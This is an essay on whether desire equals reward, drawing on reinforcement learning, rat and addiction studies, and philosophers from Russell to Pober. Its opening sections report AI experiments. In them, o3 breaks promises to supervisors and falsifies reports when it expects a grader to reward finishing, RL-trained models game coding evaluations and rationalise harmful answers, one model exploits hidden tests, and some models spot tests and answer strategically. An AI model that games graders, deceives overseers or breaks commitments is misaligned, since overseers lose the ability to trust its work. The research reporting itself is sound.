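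To check the method, they trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trying to please. On three other kinds of task, it was right about the grader and leadership copies, but the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that copy, since the original model already favoured the grader.

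They then tested OpenAI's o3 model at four stages of a reinforcement learning run meant to improve its capabilities, with no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model's choices increasingly favored the grader as training went on. When the documents instead described conflicts between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and an invented EU law, the gap changed little. This makes it less likely that the increase occurred simply because later versions were better at absorbing documents. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, but the evidence was mixed on the other two.

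In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. Some copies had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while others had learned the reverse:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
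|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times as high when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, compared with about twice as high for the early version. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

These results show more than that the model predicts reward, since changing the prediction changed what it did. However, they do not show that the model is a reward optimizer by Turner's definition. Breaking the promise both finished the task and pleased the grader, and a program can work equally well with loops or comprehensions, so the model never had to choose between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward. It also did not try to interfere with the reward signal in these tests.

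The findings are also limited to these tasks and to intermediate versions of o3 without safety training. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as dependent on context, so a model may reason about its grader when writing code but not in ordinary conversation.

### What rewarding a model for cheating changes

Højmark and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to game coding tests. The share of programs that used comprehensions differed between the two sets of documents by an average of 33 percentage points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, the difference rose only from 2 to 15 points. Training that rewards cheating can thus make a model more responsive to what it thinks a grader wants, though the effect varies greatly between models.

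A model can also learn to cheat after training on a rule against it. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a constitution that required it to be honest, avoid harm and never game an evaluation. They then used reinforcement learning in coding environments that rewarded gaming. The same reinforcement learning raised the original model's cheating rate from 3% to 38% on one set of tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. The models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward them for following it did not reduce their cheating. But they cheated less than the original model on written tasks unlike the ones in training.

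In a related experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. Models trained on the constitution reached 60% in the same number of steps, and after another 60 they were about level with the original model. In 92% of the constitution-trained models' harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The figure for the original model was 34%.

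These experiments clearly show that reward can select for behaviour a model has learned to avoid. They give little evidence that the models wanted reward, because the reasoning that Khursheed and colleagues describe is about whether a rule covers the request. Turner's account would explain the result without that desire, since training rewarded the harmful answers and so strengthened whatever reasoning produced them. But a model that wanted reward might also look for an excuse to break its rules, and its written reasoning may not reveal that motive.

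Højmark and colleagues cite a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic as evidence that training on overt reward hacking can increase misaligned behaviour in situations unlike the training. This is hard to explain if a model has learned only a narrow trick for passing tests. The model may have come to treat a grader's approval as a goal separate from the task, as Højmark and colleagues suggest, but it may also have come to see itself as the kind of system that breaks rules.

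Similar questions about motive arise outside experiments designed to study it. Højmark and colleagues report that when METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. Interest in the hidden tests fits a desire for reward, but an agent that only wanted to pass the task would be interested in them too.

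### Wanting approval for its own sake

Højmark and colleagues distinguish a *terminal* reward-seeker, which seeks a grader's approval for its own sake, from an *instrumental* one, which seeks approval to protect some other goal. The agent that eats blueberries so that training won't change its liking for raspberries is instrumental. Their measure does not separate the two kinds, because both act on what they believe the grader rewards.

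Instrumental and terminal reward-seekers should behave differently once the grader can no longer affect anything else the model cares about. An instrumental reward-seeker would then have no reason to please the grader, but a terminal one would still want its approval. To test Turner's prediction, researchers could convince a model that its answer will not affect its training or later use, then offer it a choice between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without reward.

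The hardest part of testing whether a model wants reward may be convincing it that the choice it faces is real. In some of Højmark and colleagues' transcripts, models recognized that a choice between the grader and users was a test. One model followed the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that. A researcher who looked only at its answer would have concluded that it cared more about users than about its grader.

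## Wanting without liking in animals and people

Researchers can measure pursuit and enjoyment separately in rats. They measure pursuit by counting how often a rat presses a lever for food, and enjoyment by watching its face as it eats, because rats make different expressions for pleasant and disgusting tastes. If desire is a learned value estimate and satisfaction is reward, a rat should pursue what it has enjoyed and lose interest in what it no longer enjoys. Several experiments do not fit this pattern, nor do people's accounts of their addictions.

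### Pressing a lever for spoiled food

In the early 1980s, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food. They then made the food repellent by pairing it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. When the rats got the lever back, it delivered no food, so they could not learn by pressing it that it led to food they now disliked. Rats with little training pressed less than rats whose food was still good, but rats with long training kept pressing.

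Redish (2021) writes in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* that many experiments have found this change with training. He explains it as a shift from planning to habit. A planning rat predicts that the lever will bring cheese, finds the thought of cheese disgusting and leaves the lever alone. A rat acting from habit treats pressing as a good thing to do, without considering the cheese. Damage to particular brain areas can also shift a rat from one way of choosing to the other.

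Suppose the cheese was worth 10 before the nausea and is worth −10 afterwards. A model-based agent's estimate for pressing drops to −10 before it touches the lever again. A model-free agent still has a stored value of 10 for pressing, so it presses. Its estimate is out of date, like the robot's estimate for the charger room after someone removed the charger.

However, a habit may not involve a value estimate. Redish describes the habit system as storing the best action for a situation, which sounds more like a policy. If training had only made pressing more probable, the rat would press just as often without expecting anything good, and it would not be overvaluing the lever. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

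*How cocaine addiction can change the brain* describes a similar test with 125 people, 72 of whom were dependent on cocaine and still using it. They learned by trial and error which actions earned points towards money or prevented an electric shock. The researchers then reduced the value of some outcomes. The people with cocaine dependence kept responding for the devalued outcomes more than the 53 healthy volunteers did. This could mean that cocaine strengthens habits, or that people who form habits easily are more likely to become dependent.

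Habit cannot explain all drug use. As Redish points out, someone who robs a shop to pay for drugs is not following a well-practised routine. He also mentions a teenager who starts smoking because he wrongly thinks it will make him attractive to girls, a planning error like the one made by the man with the petrol.

### A salt cue that rats had always avoided

An outdated estimate at least reflects past experience, but *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) describes rats that suddenly wanted something they had only had bad experiences with. Each time a metal lever slid briefly into view, the rats got a taste of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and they learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then depleted the rats' bodies of sodium for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed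 it, although they had only ever found such salty water disgusting.

If the rats had stored a value of −10 for the lever, that value should still have been −10, because they had not tasted salt since losing sodium and so had received no reward that could produce a positive temporal-difference error. Multiplying the stored value by a factor for bodily need would not make it positive either, since −10 times any positive number is negative.

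*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes earlier experiments with the same outcome. Rats first drank a sour or bitter liquid mixed with salt. When they later lacked sodium, they sought out the sour or bitter liquid and drank it even without salt. They too had never tasted salt while they needed it.

A planner could behave this way if it knew that the lever predicts salt and could work out that salt is good for a body short of sodium. But the rats had no experience from which to learn the second fact. The evaluation must have come from a built-in mechanism, presumably evolved, that takes the body's state into account. The robot in the corridor has no such mechanism and can only predict rewards from rewards it has already received.

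In the 1980s, the psychologist Frederick Toates suggested that the attraction of a learned cue depends on the body's current state, as *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* recounts. Researchers already knew that pleasure depends on the body's state too. Food tastes better to a hungry animal, and very salty water tastes good to one that lacks sodium. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* presents a computational model of a similar idea, in which the body's needs change how learned values affect choice.

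The rats needed salt and would have liked its taste more than before, so going for the lever was not a mistake. The experiment is good evidence against equating desire with a stored estimate, but it is not an example of a desire whose object fails to satisfy.

It is also unclear how the brain produces this sudden wanting. Robinson and Berridge found heightened activity in several regions, including one that contains many of the neurons that release the chemical dopamine, and the nucleus accumbens, which receives much of it. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not change how much rats wanted salt.

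### Drugs that people no longer enjoy

People with addictions often want a drug intensely long after it has stopped giving them pleasure, even when they recognize the harm it does, according to the review *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*. This seems the clearest case of wanting without liking, but the evidence depends on people reporting their pleasure accurately. Redish also mentions studies from the 1950s and 1960s that let people electrically stimulate their own brains. They did not always rate the stimulation they sought most as the most pleasant.

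Even in rats, the value of a drug depends on how researchers measure it. In one common test, the number of lever presses required for each dose of cocaine doubles, from one for the first dose to 1,024 for the eleventh. Rats will press more times for cocaine than for saccharin, a sweetener. Yet when Serge Ahmed's laboratory gave the same rats a choice between a cocaine lever and a saccharin lever, they reliably chose saccharin.

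Redish thinks the most likely explanation is that habit controls the repeated pressing while planning controls the choice, and that the two systems assign cocaine different values. If so, there may be no single answer to how much a given rat wants cocaine. A minority of rats choose cocaine over the alternative, and these are the same rats that will cross an electrified floor to get it.

### An error signal that learning cannot cancel

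A value estimate can explain some of this if drugs interfere with the process that corrects the estimate. Dopamine neurons fire in bursts when an animal gets a reward it did not expect. Once a cue reliably predicts the reward, the neurons respond to the cue instead, and if the reward then fails to arrive, they pause. A temporal-difference error behaves in roughly the same way, and many researchers think dopamine carries that error.

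Cocaine and several other drugs raise dopamine directly. In 2004, Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, proposed that they therefore produce a positive error however well the animal has predicted the reward. His formula is:

error = max( γᵈ [ R + V(s′) ] − V(s) + D, D )

Here d is the time the agent spent in state s before taking the drug, R is the drug's ordinary reward, and D is the dopamine surge the drug adds. Without the drug, D is 0, so Redish's formula as written never gives an error below 0. But he intends it to reduce to normal learning in that case, in which an outcome worse than expected lowers the estimate.

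Suppose R is 10, D is 1, α is 0.5, and there is no discounting. The agent already values the drug correctly at 10, so ordinary learning would have stopped. With the surge, the error is 10 − 10 + 1 = 1, and the estimate rises to 10.5. At the next dose, the first expression in the formula gives 0.5, but the error cannot fall below D, so it is 1 again and the estimate rises to 11. After twenty doses in total, the estimate is 20. Even if the ordinary reward then fell to 0, the next dose would raise the estimate to 20.5. The model can therefore describe someone who wants a drug more and more while enjoying it less.

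This result depends on the lower limit on the error. If the surge were an extra reward of 1, the estimate would settle at 11, which would be correct. In Redish's model, the surge raises the estimate without adding to what the agent gets. It therefore fills only one of the two roles of reward that de Font-Reaulx distinguishes, acting as a teaching signal but not as part of the quantity to maximize.

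In Redish's simulations, an agent chose the drug more often the more it had already taken, but it could still switch to an alternative if the reward was large enough. He suggests this is why treatment programmes that give people vouchers for staying off drugs have some success, and why they should work best early on. Raising the cost of the drug also reduced its use, though only about half as steeply as it reduced the pursuit of ordinary rewards.

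Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that a real estimate would rise forever, because the body adapts to drugs. When he made each dose weaken the effect of all rewards and surges by 1%, the estimates stayed finite and the agent behaved much as before.

### Testing the model with blocking

In an effect known as *blocking*, a rat that has learned that a tone predicts food learns little about a light that later comes on with the tone. The tone already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from. The model predicts that a drug should always produce an error, so the rat should learn about the light as well.

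Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this with cocaine in 2007 and found that blocking did occur, contrary to the prediction. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders*, argued that cocaine was a poor test. Cocaine keeps released dopamine active for longer but makes dopamine neurons fire less. Nicotine increases their bursts of firing, which are supposed to make up the error signal.

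They gave 134 rats either food or nicotine. For ten days, one cue accompanied the reward for some rats but not for others. For four more days, a new cue accompanied it for every rat. Finally, the rats could press a lever that briefly turned on the new cue, or another lever that did nothing. The table gives the share of presses that went to the cue's lever, where 50% would mean no preference:

| Reward | An earlier cue already predicted it | No earlier cue predicted it |
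|---|---|---|
| Food | 59% | 69% |
| Nicotine | 57% | 55% |

The earlier cue reduced learning about the new one with food but made no significant difference with nicotine, as Redish's model predicts. However, neither nicotine group pressed for the new cue significantly more than chance. If the rats learned little about it in either group, the experiment could hardly have detected blocking by the earlier cue.

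Jaffe and colleagues then examined the seven rats that had responded most to the first nicotine cue. These rats gave 74% of their presses to the second cue's lever, compared with 50% among the rats that had responded least. There was no such difference with food. Redish later described this as "exactly as predicted", on the grounds that only some users become addicted. But results from seven rats selected by their earlier responses are weak evidence for defending a model against a contrary finding.

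In another experiment, Marks and colleagues (2010) trained rats on two levers that delivered equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. In Redish's model, the remaining lever should have gained value, because every dose adds some, but the rats' behaviour did not fit this prediction. Redish now suggests that most animals regulate their drug intake and that his model applies to a minority that lose control.

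His prediction about dopamine has more support. Researchers have observed one surge in response to the cue and another in response to the drug, although each occurs in a different part of the nucleus accumbens. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) revises the model so that long-term use raises the level a reward must exceed to count as good. This version predicts that blocking will occur with cocaine.

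### Wanting more than one expects to like

Redish treats desire as a value estimate and explains how the estimate goes wrong. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, thinks that wanting and predicting are different processes. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) argued that dopamine gives rewards and their cues *incentive salience*, which makes them grab attention and attract the animal. They call this "wanting", in quotation marks, to distinguish it from a considered wish. They concluded that dopamine produces neither pleasure nor learned predictions.

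Rats' facial expressions are one reason to separate wanting from pleasure. Changing rats' dopamine levels altered how strongly they pursued a reward, but not their expressions of pleasure when they got it. Changing their brains' opioid signals did alter those expressions.

Berridge and Aldridge (2008) state the claim in terms borrowed from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. *Remembered utility* is how good a person remembers something being, *predicted utility* is how good they expect it to be, and *experienced utility* is how good it turns out to be. *Decision utility* is how strongly they pursue it, and incentive salience is one form of decision utility.

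Suppose a smoker remembers her last cigarette as a 2 out of 10 for enjoyment and correctly expects the next to be a 2, but the smell of smoke makes her want one with a strength of 9. Gilbert and Wilson's definition of wanting as a prediction of liking would put her desire at 2. Her prediction is correct, so no disappointment will weaken her desire. Someone who miswants tortilla chips, by contrast, expects to enjoy them.

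A robot could have the same fault if something added 7 to the lamp room's score at the moment of choice. It might correctly estimate the lamp room at 2 and another room at 5, yet go to the lamp room because 2 + 7 is greater than 5. The fault would be in how the robot turns its estimates into actions, so on Berridge's account a mistaken desire need not be an overvaluation. One could still treat reward as satisfaction, but the value estimate would no longer correspond to desire.

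Berridge defended this separation again in a 2023 paper, *Separating desire from prediction of outcome value*. The salt experiment shows that an animal can want something it has no memory of liking, but not that it can want something more than it expects to like it. A rat that could judge salt by its body's present needs might have predicted that the salt would taste good. Cases in which people want drugs they no longer expect to enjoy are more relevant to this stronger claim, but that evidence relies heavily on what people report.

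*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) argues that wanting and liking normally go together, except when long practice has made behaviour automatic. It points out that the two can differ just because they occur at different times. If an animal has a 50% chance of getting juice worth 1, its wanting beforehand should be 0.5 and its liking when the juice arrives should be 1. This difference in timing explains some mismatches, but not the strong pursuit of something that reliably gives no pleasure.

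### Liking as an early estimate

Berridge's separation of wanting from liking leaves open why an animal should have both systems. *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (Dayan, 2022) suggests that liking is itself an estimate. An animal's survival depends on the nutrition in its food, but digestion takes time. By the time the gut has assessed a meal, the animal has done many other things and cannot easily tell which action led to the result. Taste provides an immediate guess, which the gut's later assessment can confirm or cancel.

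Dayan treats this guess as a potential Φ of the kind used in reward shaping. Without discounting, the temporal-difference error becomes:

error = R + [ Φ(s′) − Φ(s) ] + V(s′) − V(s)

In his model, R is the nutritional value that the gut signals, and the pleasure of tasting comes from the rise in Φ. Because Φ is a potential, a misleading taste cannot distort the final estimate.

He simulated three flavours. The first was sweet but had no nutritional value (Φ = 2, R = 0), the second was nutritious but not sweet (Φ = 0, R = 2), and the third was moderately sweet and equally nutritious (Φ = 1, R = 1). The first quickly became attractive and then lost its value. The second gained value slowly but ended with the highest value. The third reached its correct value quickly because its sweetness matched its nutritional value.

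A shortened version of the sweet, empty case shows how the correction works. An animal sees food, tastes it and digests it. All estimates start at 0, and α is 0.4, as in Dayan's simulation. On the first tasting, Φ rises from 0 to 2, so the error is 2 and the estimate for seeing the food rises to 0.8. Digestion yields nothing, so Φ falls back to 0, the error is −2, and the estimate for the moment after tasting falls to −0.8. At later meals, that negative estimate counts against the pleasure of tasting. Over the first five meals, the estimate for seeing the food is 0.80, 0.96, 0.86, 0.69 and 0.52, and it keeps falling toward 0.

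If the pleasure of the taste were an ordinary reward of 2, the estimate would settle at 2 and the animal would go on wanting the food. So Dayan's account moves satisfaction, at least in the sense of enjoyment, from the reward row of the comparison to the estimate row. Enjoyment can then be mistaken too. An animal that likes the empty food overestimates it while eating, and its disappointment comes later, from the gut. Conversely, the animal ends up rightly wanting the nutritious food that is not sweet, without liking it.

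Researchers can study taste and nutrition separately by letting an animal lick one liquid while a tube delivers a different one to its stomach. Such experiments suggest that how much animals go on eating depends more on what reaches the gut than on taste. Signals from the gut travel along the vagus nerve to the dopamine system. In one study, the non-nutritious sweetener sucralose released as much dopamine in one brain region as sugar did, as Dayan would expect if a pleasant taste contributes to the error. But he knew of no experiment comparing his three flavours, so the pattern he simulated remains a prediction.

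Some findings fit the theory poorly. Fructose can taste sweeter than glucose and is useful to the body, yet it does not seem to produce the gut signals that make animals want more. Under the theory, the guess should also last until digestion is complete, but when animals get nutritious and empty pellets less than two minutes apart, they often credit the wrong one.

Liking also changes with experience. An animal that falls ill after eating a harmless food can come to find that food disgusting. It may then avoid the food and never learn that it was harmless, as in the hot stove effect. But when animals discover that a food is nutritious, their wanting for it increases much more than their liking does. This supports Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking.

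Dayan's learning rule also doesn't explain the salt experiment by itself. When the rats first saw the lever after losing sodium, their stored value for it would still be negative, and the rule could raise that value only after they tasted the salt again. Dayan leaves open how much the kind of wanting he describes can influence planning.

In a more speculative version of the theory, there is no external reward, so R is always 0. Dayan suggests that evolution may have given animals a built-in estimate of something like how long they can expect to live, based on the state of their bodies. A change that raises this estimate would act as a reward. Both the pleasure of a sweet taste and the gut's signals about the meal would be estimates of how the food affects the animal's survival, and either could be wrong.

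## Whether reward settles what an agent really wants

The designer's choice of rewards determines whether the robot in the corridor has made a mistake. Nobody chooses a person's rewards in that way, and Dayan's most speculative theory has no external reward. Calling a person's desire mistaken therefore requires some other way to determine what the person really wants. Reward might still do this if it is something inside the person, but philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether it can.

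They would disagree about the robot too. Suppose it again values the lamp room at 8 and the charger room at 2, when the rewards are 0 and 10 respectively, so it goes to the lamp room. Whether it wants the lamp, and whether that desire is mistaken, depends on what a desire is.

### Whatever ends the restlessness

In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Bertrand Russell rejects as "radically mistaken" the usual view that a desire begins with the thought of something absent, such as food, and that this thought leads people to act. His first evidence comes from psychoanalysis, where patients often act towards ends other than the ones they profess. He then bases his definitions on animals, because we can judge what they want only from what they do. A hungry animal is restless, goes where it has often found food, sniffs about, eats, and then perhaps lies down to sleep.

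Russell defines desire by this pattern. A *behaviour-cycle* is a series of an animal's movements that tends to cause a certain result and continues until that result occurs, unless death, an accident or a new cycle interrupts it. The *purpose* of the cycle is the result that ends it, normally with a period of quiet. The animal *desires* that purpose while the cycle lasts.

An animal need not have the purpose of its behavior in mind. A bird building its first nest cannot foresee the chicks it will raise there. Russell describes the basic element of desire as "a push, not a pull", because discomfort keeps the animal moving until something relieves it.

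A conscious desire also includes a belief about what will bring relief, and Russell points out that this belief can be false. For example, people have an impulse to hurt those they hate, and come to believe that punishment will reform the people they punish. He thinks criminal law would have been less severe if its real purpose had been reform. Russell doubts that people who believe this are hiding their real motive from themselves. Most have never studied their own behaviour, so an observer may know what they want better than they do.

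Russell's theory gives mistaken desire a clear test, which is to watch what stops the search. But he admits that a river also flows until it reaches the sea, and that an animal that falls off a cliff may struggle until it hits the ground. He denies that the animal wanted to land, partly because animals that survive a fall tend not to repeat it. That reason goes beyond his definition, because it depends on what the animal does after the cycle has ended.

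### The apple and the punch

Ludwig Wittgenstein objected to the view that the object of a desire is whatever ends it in section 22 of *Philosophical Remarks*. He imagined wanting to eat an apple and losing his appetite when someone punched him in the stomach. The view implies that the punch was what he had wanted.

Baumann (2020), in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, explains the point behind the joke. For Wittgenstein, the connection between a desire and its object is part of what makes it that desire, so a desire for an apple is for an apple whatever happens next. On Russell's theory the connection is causal, so we have to wait and see what the desire was for. Griffin (2015), in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, calls the objection "seemingly overwhelming" and notes that Russell had earlier used essentially the same argument against William James.

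Russell's definitions allow a partial reply. A man looking for an apple makes movements that tend to lead to apples, not to punches, so the punch looks like an interruption. But suppose he learns that a certain pill takes away his appetite, and starts going to the medicine cabinet whenever he feels hungry. These movements tend to lead to the pill, and the pill ends them, so by Russell's definitions he now desires the pill. That may be true, but it would be odd to conclude that he had only ever wanted apples for the same relief.

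An agent that seizes its reward signal is like the man with the pill. Suppose the robot searches until it receives a reward of 10, then finds a way to send itself the 10 without charging. Its search ends just as it would in the charger room, so on Russell's account it has got what it wanted. But if it wanted to charge, it has removed the desire without fulfilling it. Turner's trash-collecting agent wants the trash put away, so it has a reason to leave the reward button alone.

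Unlike relief, a reward strengthens the behaviour that led to it. The punch stops the man from looking for an apple, but it does not teach him to look for punches. A theory that defines desire by what an agent learns from therefore does not imply that he wanted the punch, but the button is still a problem for it.

### Treating something as a reward

According to Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder hold that to desire something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward, and that a reward is whatever triggers the kind of learning that makes behaviour more likely. For example, Juan, a beginner at dancing, takes the right step back and his partner smiles. If the smile triggers this learning, Juan desires the smile or something it signifies, such as his partner's approval. He still has the desire when he is asleep, because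 his reward system would still respond to a smile in the same way.

The theory's main attraction is that it connects desire with action without equating the two. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, but gets no pleasure from it and sees no reason to do it. If desire were just a disposition to act, this man would want radios to be on. Arpaly and Schroeder say he doesn't, because he has only the disposition.

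The reward system tracks both the reward an agent is receiving and the reward it expects. Arpaly and Schroeder base desire on received reward, so an agent who overvalues something has a false expectation, not a false desire. Pober tests this with two characters. Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. He buys one as an adult and his mouth waters, but he finds it much too sweet. Marge expects to hate frog legs, tries them to be polite and loves them. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory implies that Marge had wanted frog legs all along and that Homer had not wanted a Milky Way since childhood.

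A defender can say that Marge always wanted food that tastes like chicken and did not know that frog legs do. On this account, Homer wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed the bar would provide it, much as Williams's man wants gin and mistakes petrol for it. Pober accepts that this account is coherent, but he finds it more natural to say that Homer really did want the bar and that Marge came to want frog legs after trying them.

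Pober has a stronger argument from timing. A desire has to move someone before they get what they want, but received reward comes only when they get it. Expected reward comes early enough to cause the action. He therefore proposes that to desire something is to expect it to be rewarding, provided the expectation comes from the reward system. Homer's watering mouth is a sign of such an expectation, while Marge's dislike of frog legs was based on a belief.

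Arpaly and Schroeder had already rejected this proposal, because predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, describe the usual contrast with belief, that it would be wrong to give up a desire merely because it is frustrated. Pober replies that this contrast concerns how people should treat the two states, not what the states represent. Someone might believe that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow and also want it to be. If the day is overcast, they should drop the belief but can go on wishing for sun. He concludes that a desire can have the same content as a prediction, as long as we do not treat it like a predictive belief.

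But learning updates expected reward just as it updates a predictive belief. When Homer's bar disappoints him, the reward system lowers its expectation for the next one. By contrast, a cloudy day does not show the person in Boston that the sunshine they want is worth less than they thought. Pober's example shows that a desire can survive a failed prediction, but his theory requires a desire that the failure corrects.

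What counts as desire also affects how much blame a person deserves. Arpaly and Schroeder argue that drugs inflate the reward system's expected reward, which adds a motivating force that is not part of the person's desire. They conclude that an addicted person is less to blame than someone moved just as strongly by desire alone. If expected reward is desire, as Pober proposes, the added force is part of the desire and this argument for leniency fails. Both sides rely on findings by Berridge and Robinson, and Pober acknowledges that they interpret those findings differently.

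The reward theory also has odd consequences for trained agents. If a programmer freezes the robot's estimates, the robot still goes to the charger room but learns nothing from what it finds there. The theory seems to imply that the robot no longer wants anything. If the robot is still learning and has found the button, the theory implies that it really wants to press it.

In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin considers whether a person's innate reward function could represent their most fundamental values, since they learn their other values from it. He thinks a life with a lot of reward could be good in many ways. It would probably include food, friendship and little pain, as well as knowledge and skill if people find learning rewarding. But electrical stimulation of the brain might bring just as much reward. People also seem to have several learning systems, which may use different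 reward functions. If a cigarette counts as a reward in one system but not in another, reward alone doesn't settle whether the smoker really wants it.

### Progress towards a goal

Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, reverse the order of explanation. Instead of explaining goals by reward, they explain reward by goals. They start from the body, which works to keep water, food and warmth near certain levels, or *setpoints*. An agent's reward is the amount by which it gets closer to them:

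R = δ(before) − δ(after)

Here δ is the distance between the agent's current state and its setpoints. Suppose someone is 4 units short of water and 3 short of food. The straight-line distance is √(4² + 3²) = 5. One unit of water reduces it to √(3² + 3²) = 4.24, a reward of 0.76. One unit of food reduces it to √(4² + 2²) = 4.47, a reward of 0.53. After enough water, food becomes more rewarding. The agent can calculate these rewards from its own needs, so nobody else has to assign them.

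Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also acquire setpoints for things like wealth, health and moral worth. If a student decides to become a lawyer, studying becomes rewarding because it brings her closer to that goal. This seems more realistic than the idea that she compares the total reward of every possible career. It also helps explain why people work hard to climb a mountain or finish a puzzle when finishing is the only apparent reward.

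In an experiment by Juechems and others, people ran a virtual zoo and chose between offers of lions and elephants. Their earnings depended on whichever animal they had fewer of. Both the offers and the current shortage affected their choices, and activity in one part of the brain tracked how far each choice reduced the imbalance. The results fit the theory, but keeping the animals balanced also earned more money, so people who only wanted money would have made similar choices.

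Some behaviour does not fit the setpoint account. Animals keep eating after researchers have put food directly into their stomachs, and hungry animals drink saccharin solution, which has no nutritional value. Juechems and Summerfield accept that liking alone drives some behaviour, whatever the current setpoint.

A more serious problem is where the goals come from. The setpoint for water may be innate, but the goal of becoming a lawyer is not. In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses a goal for the reward it expects. Juechems and Summerfield admit that this explanation becomes circular if reward is progress towards a goal. They suggest that some goals start as means to simpler ones and that others come from friends or advertising. But they say that they do not know how goals arise, and that the process is probably partly arbitrary.

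De Font-Reaulx argues that if people learn new goals, they need some target that makes one goal better to learn than another. But the goals they want for their own sake were supposed to be that target. If the target is some further goal, the same question arises about that goal.

Wittgenstein's punch is also a problem for the theory. If the punch removes the man's hunger and thirst by moving his setpoints to where he already is, his distance from them falls from 5 to 0, so he gets the same reward as if he had eaten and drunk everything he needed. We can avoid this by measuring progress only toward the goals he had before the punch. The theory would then imply that he did not get what he wanted, but it would not show whether what he wanted was worth wanting.

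### Values in how an agent divides the world

Aronowitz argues that neither reward nor expected value includes everything an agent values. Her main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha's beliefs, feelings and choices are now secular, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy rather than, for example, whether to have something spicy. Aronowitz thinks Masha still partly values her old way of life, and that this value survives in her *state space*, the set of distinctions she uses to plan.

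In some agents, the state space only reflects the reward. Aronowitz imagines an artificial agent that has to find its way out of hedge mazes. Its designer fixes the reward first, then picks the representation with the highest value:

value of a representation = expected reward of the best plan that uses it − cost of computing with it

A simple floor plan would probably work best. An agent that trims the hedges would also need to know their height. In both cases the reward determines which distinctions are useful, so the distinctions add nothing to what the agent values.

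The distinctions people draw also come from language, culture and their own past. In one study that Aronowitz cites, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when someone changed direction, where French also tends to use a new verb. This is evidence that people do not choose their distinctions just to get more reward. It does not show that the distinctions are values, since a French speaker need not care whether someone turns.

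Her case for counting them as values depends more on how they affect choices. Hamza always picks the option he thinks is best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares single and double panes and chooses double. Suppose he correctly estimates that double-paned windows kill an average of 5 birds a year and single-paned ones kill 6, so he has chosen the better option. But if coated windows kill 1 bird a year and uncoated ones kill 10, he has overlooked a much more important difference. He knows that coatings matter but does not think of them when he plans. He can therefore make a choice that is bad by his own standards without overvaluing anything.

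Aronowitz says that Hamza is ambivalent about birds if he consistently ignores the distinctions that matter to them, though we might instead say that he cares about birds but thinks badly about windows. He could resolve the conflict by changing how he plans or by caring less about birds. In a reverse case, Zaid has no interest in birds but picks up bird-related distinctions from his brother. Aronowitz argues that this gives him some reason to start caring about birds, though she is not sure others will find this intuitive.

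We can't tell which of two states someone prefers just from the fact that they distinguish them. A man who clears nests out of roofs and a conservationist both sort houses by whether they have birds in them. Their state spaces might be the same, so something else has to determine which of them wants the birds to stay.

### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx asks what the reward function corresponds to in people, if anything. In reinforcement learning, reward is both the teaching signal and the quantity to maximize, but he thinks different things play these two roles in people. On his view, a person's mind tries to estimate and maximize what he calls *basic value*, and reward signals are evidence of how much of it there is.

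He compares this with sight. The light reaching the retina carries information about how far away an object is, but the brain represents the distance, not the light. Similarly, a pleasant taste can be evidence that a food is worth eating. A signal that someone produces by stimulating their own brain is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion. A person who knows where the signal comes from can discount it, so they have no reason to seek more.

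Evidence other than reward can also change a desire. In one of de Font-Reaulx's examples, someone wants a donut, reads that it contains 600 calories and then wants it less, without receiving any reward in between.

In the formal version, a hidden parameter θ determines the basic value of each step, u_θ(s, a, s′). Its true setting, θ*, never changes. The agent cannot observe θ*, but after each step it receives a signal o, which takes the place of reward in the usual update:

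V(s) ← V(s) + α [ o + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

De Font-Reaulx gives a sufficient condition for this to work, which we can write as:

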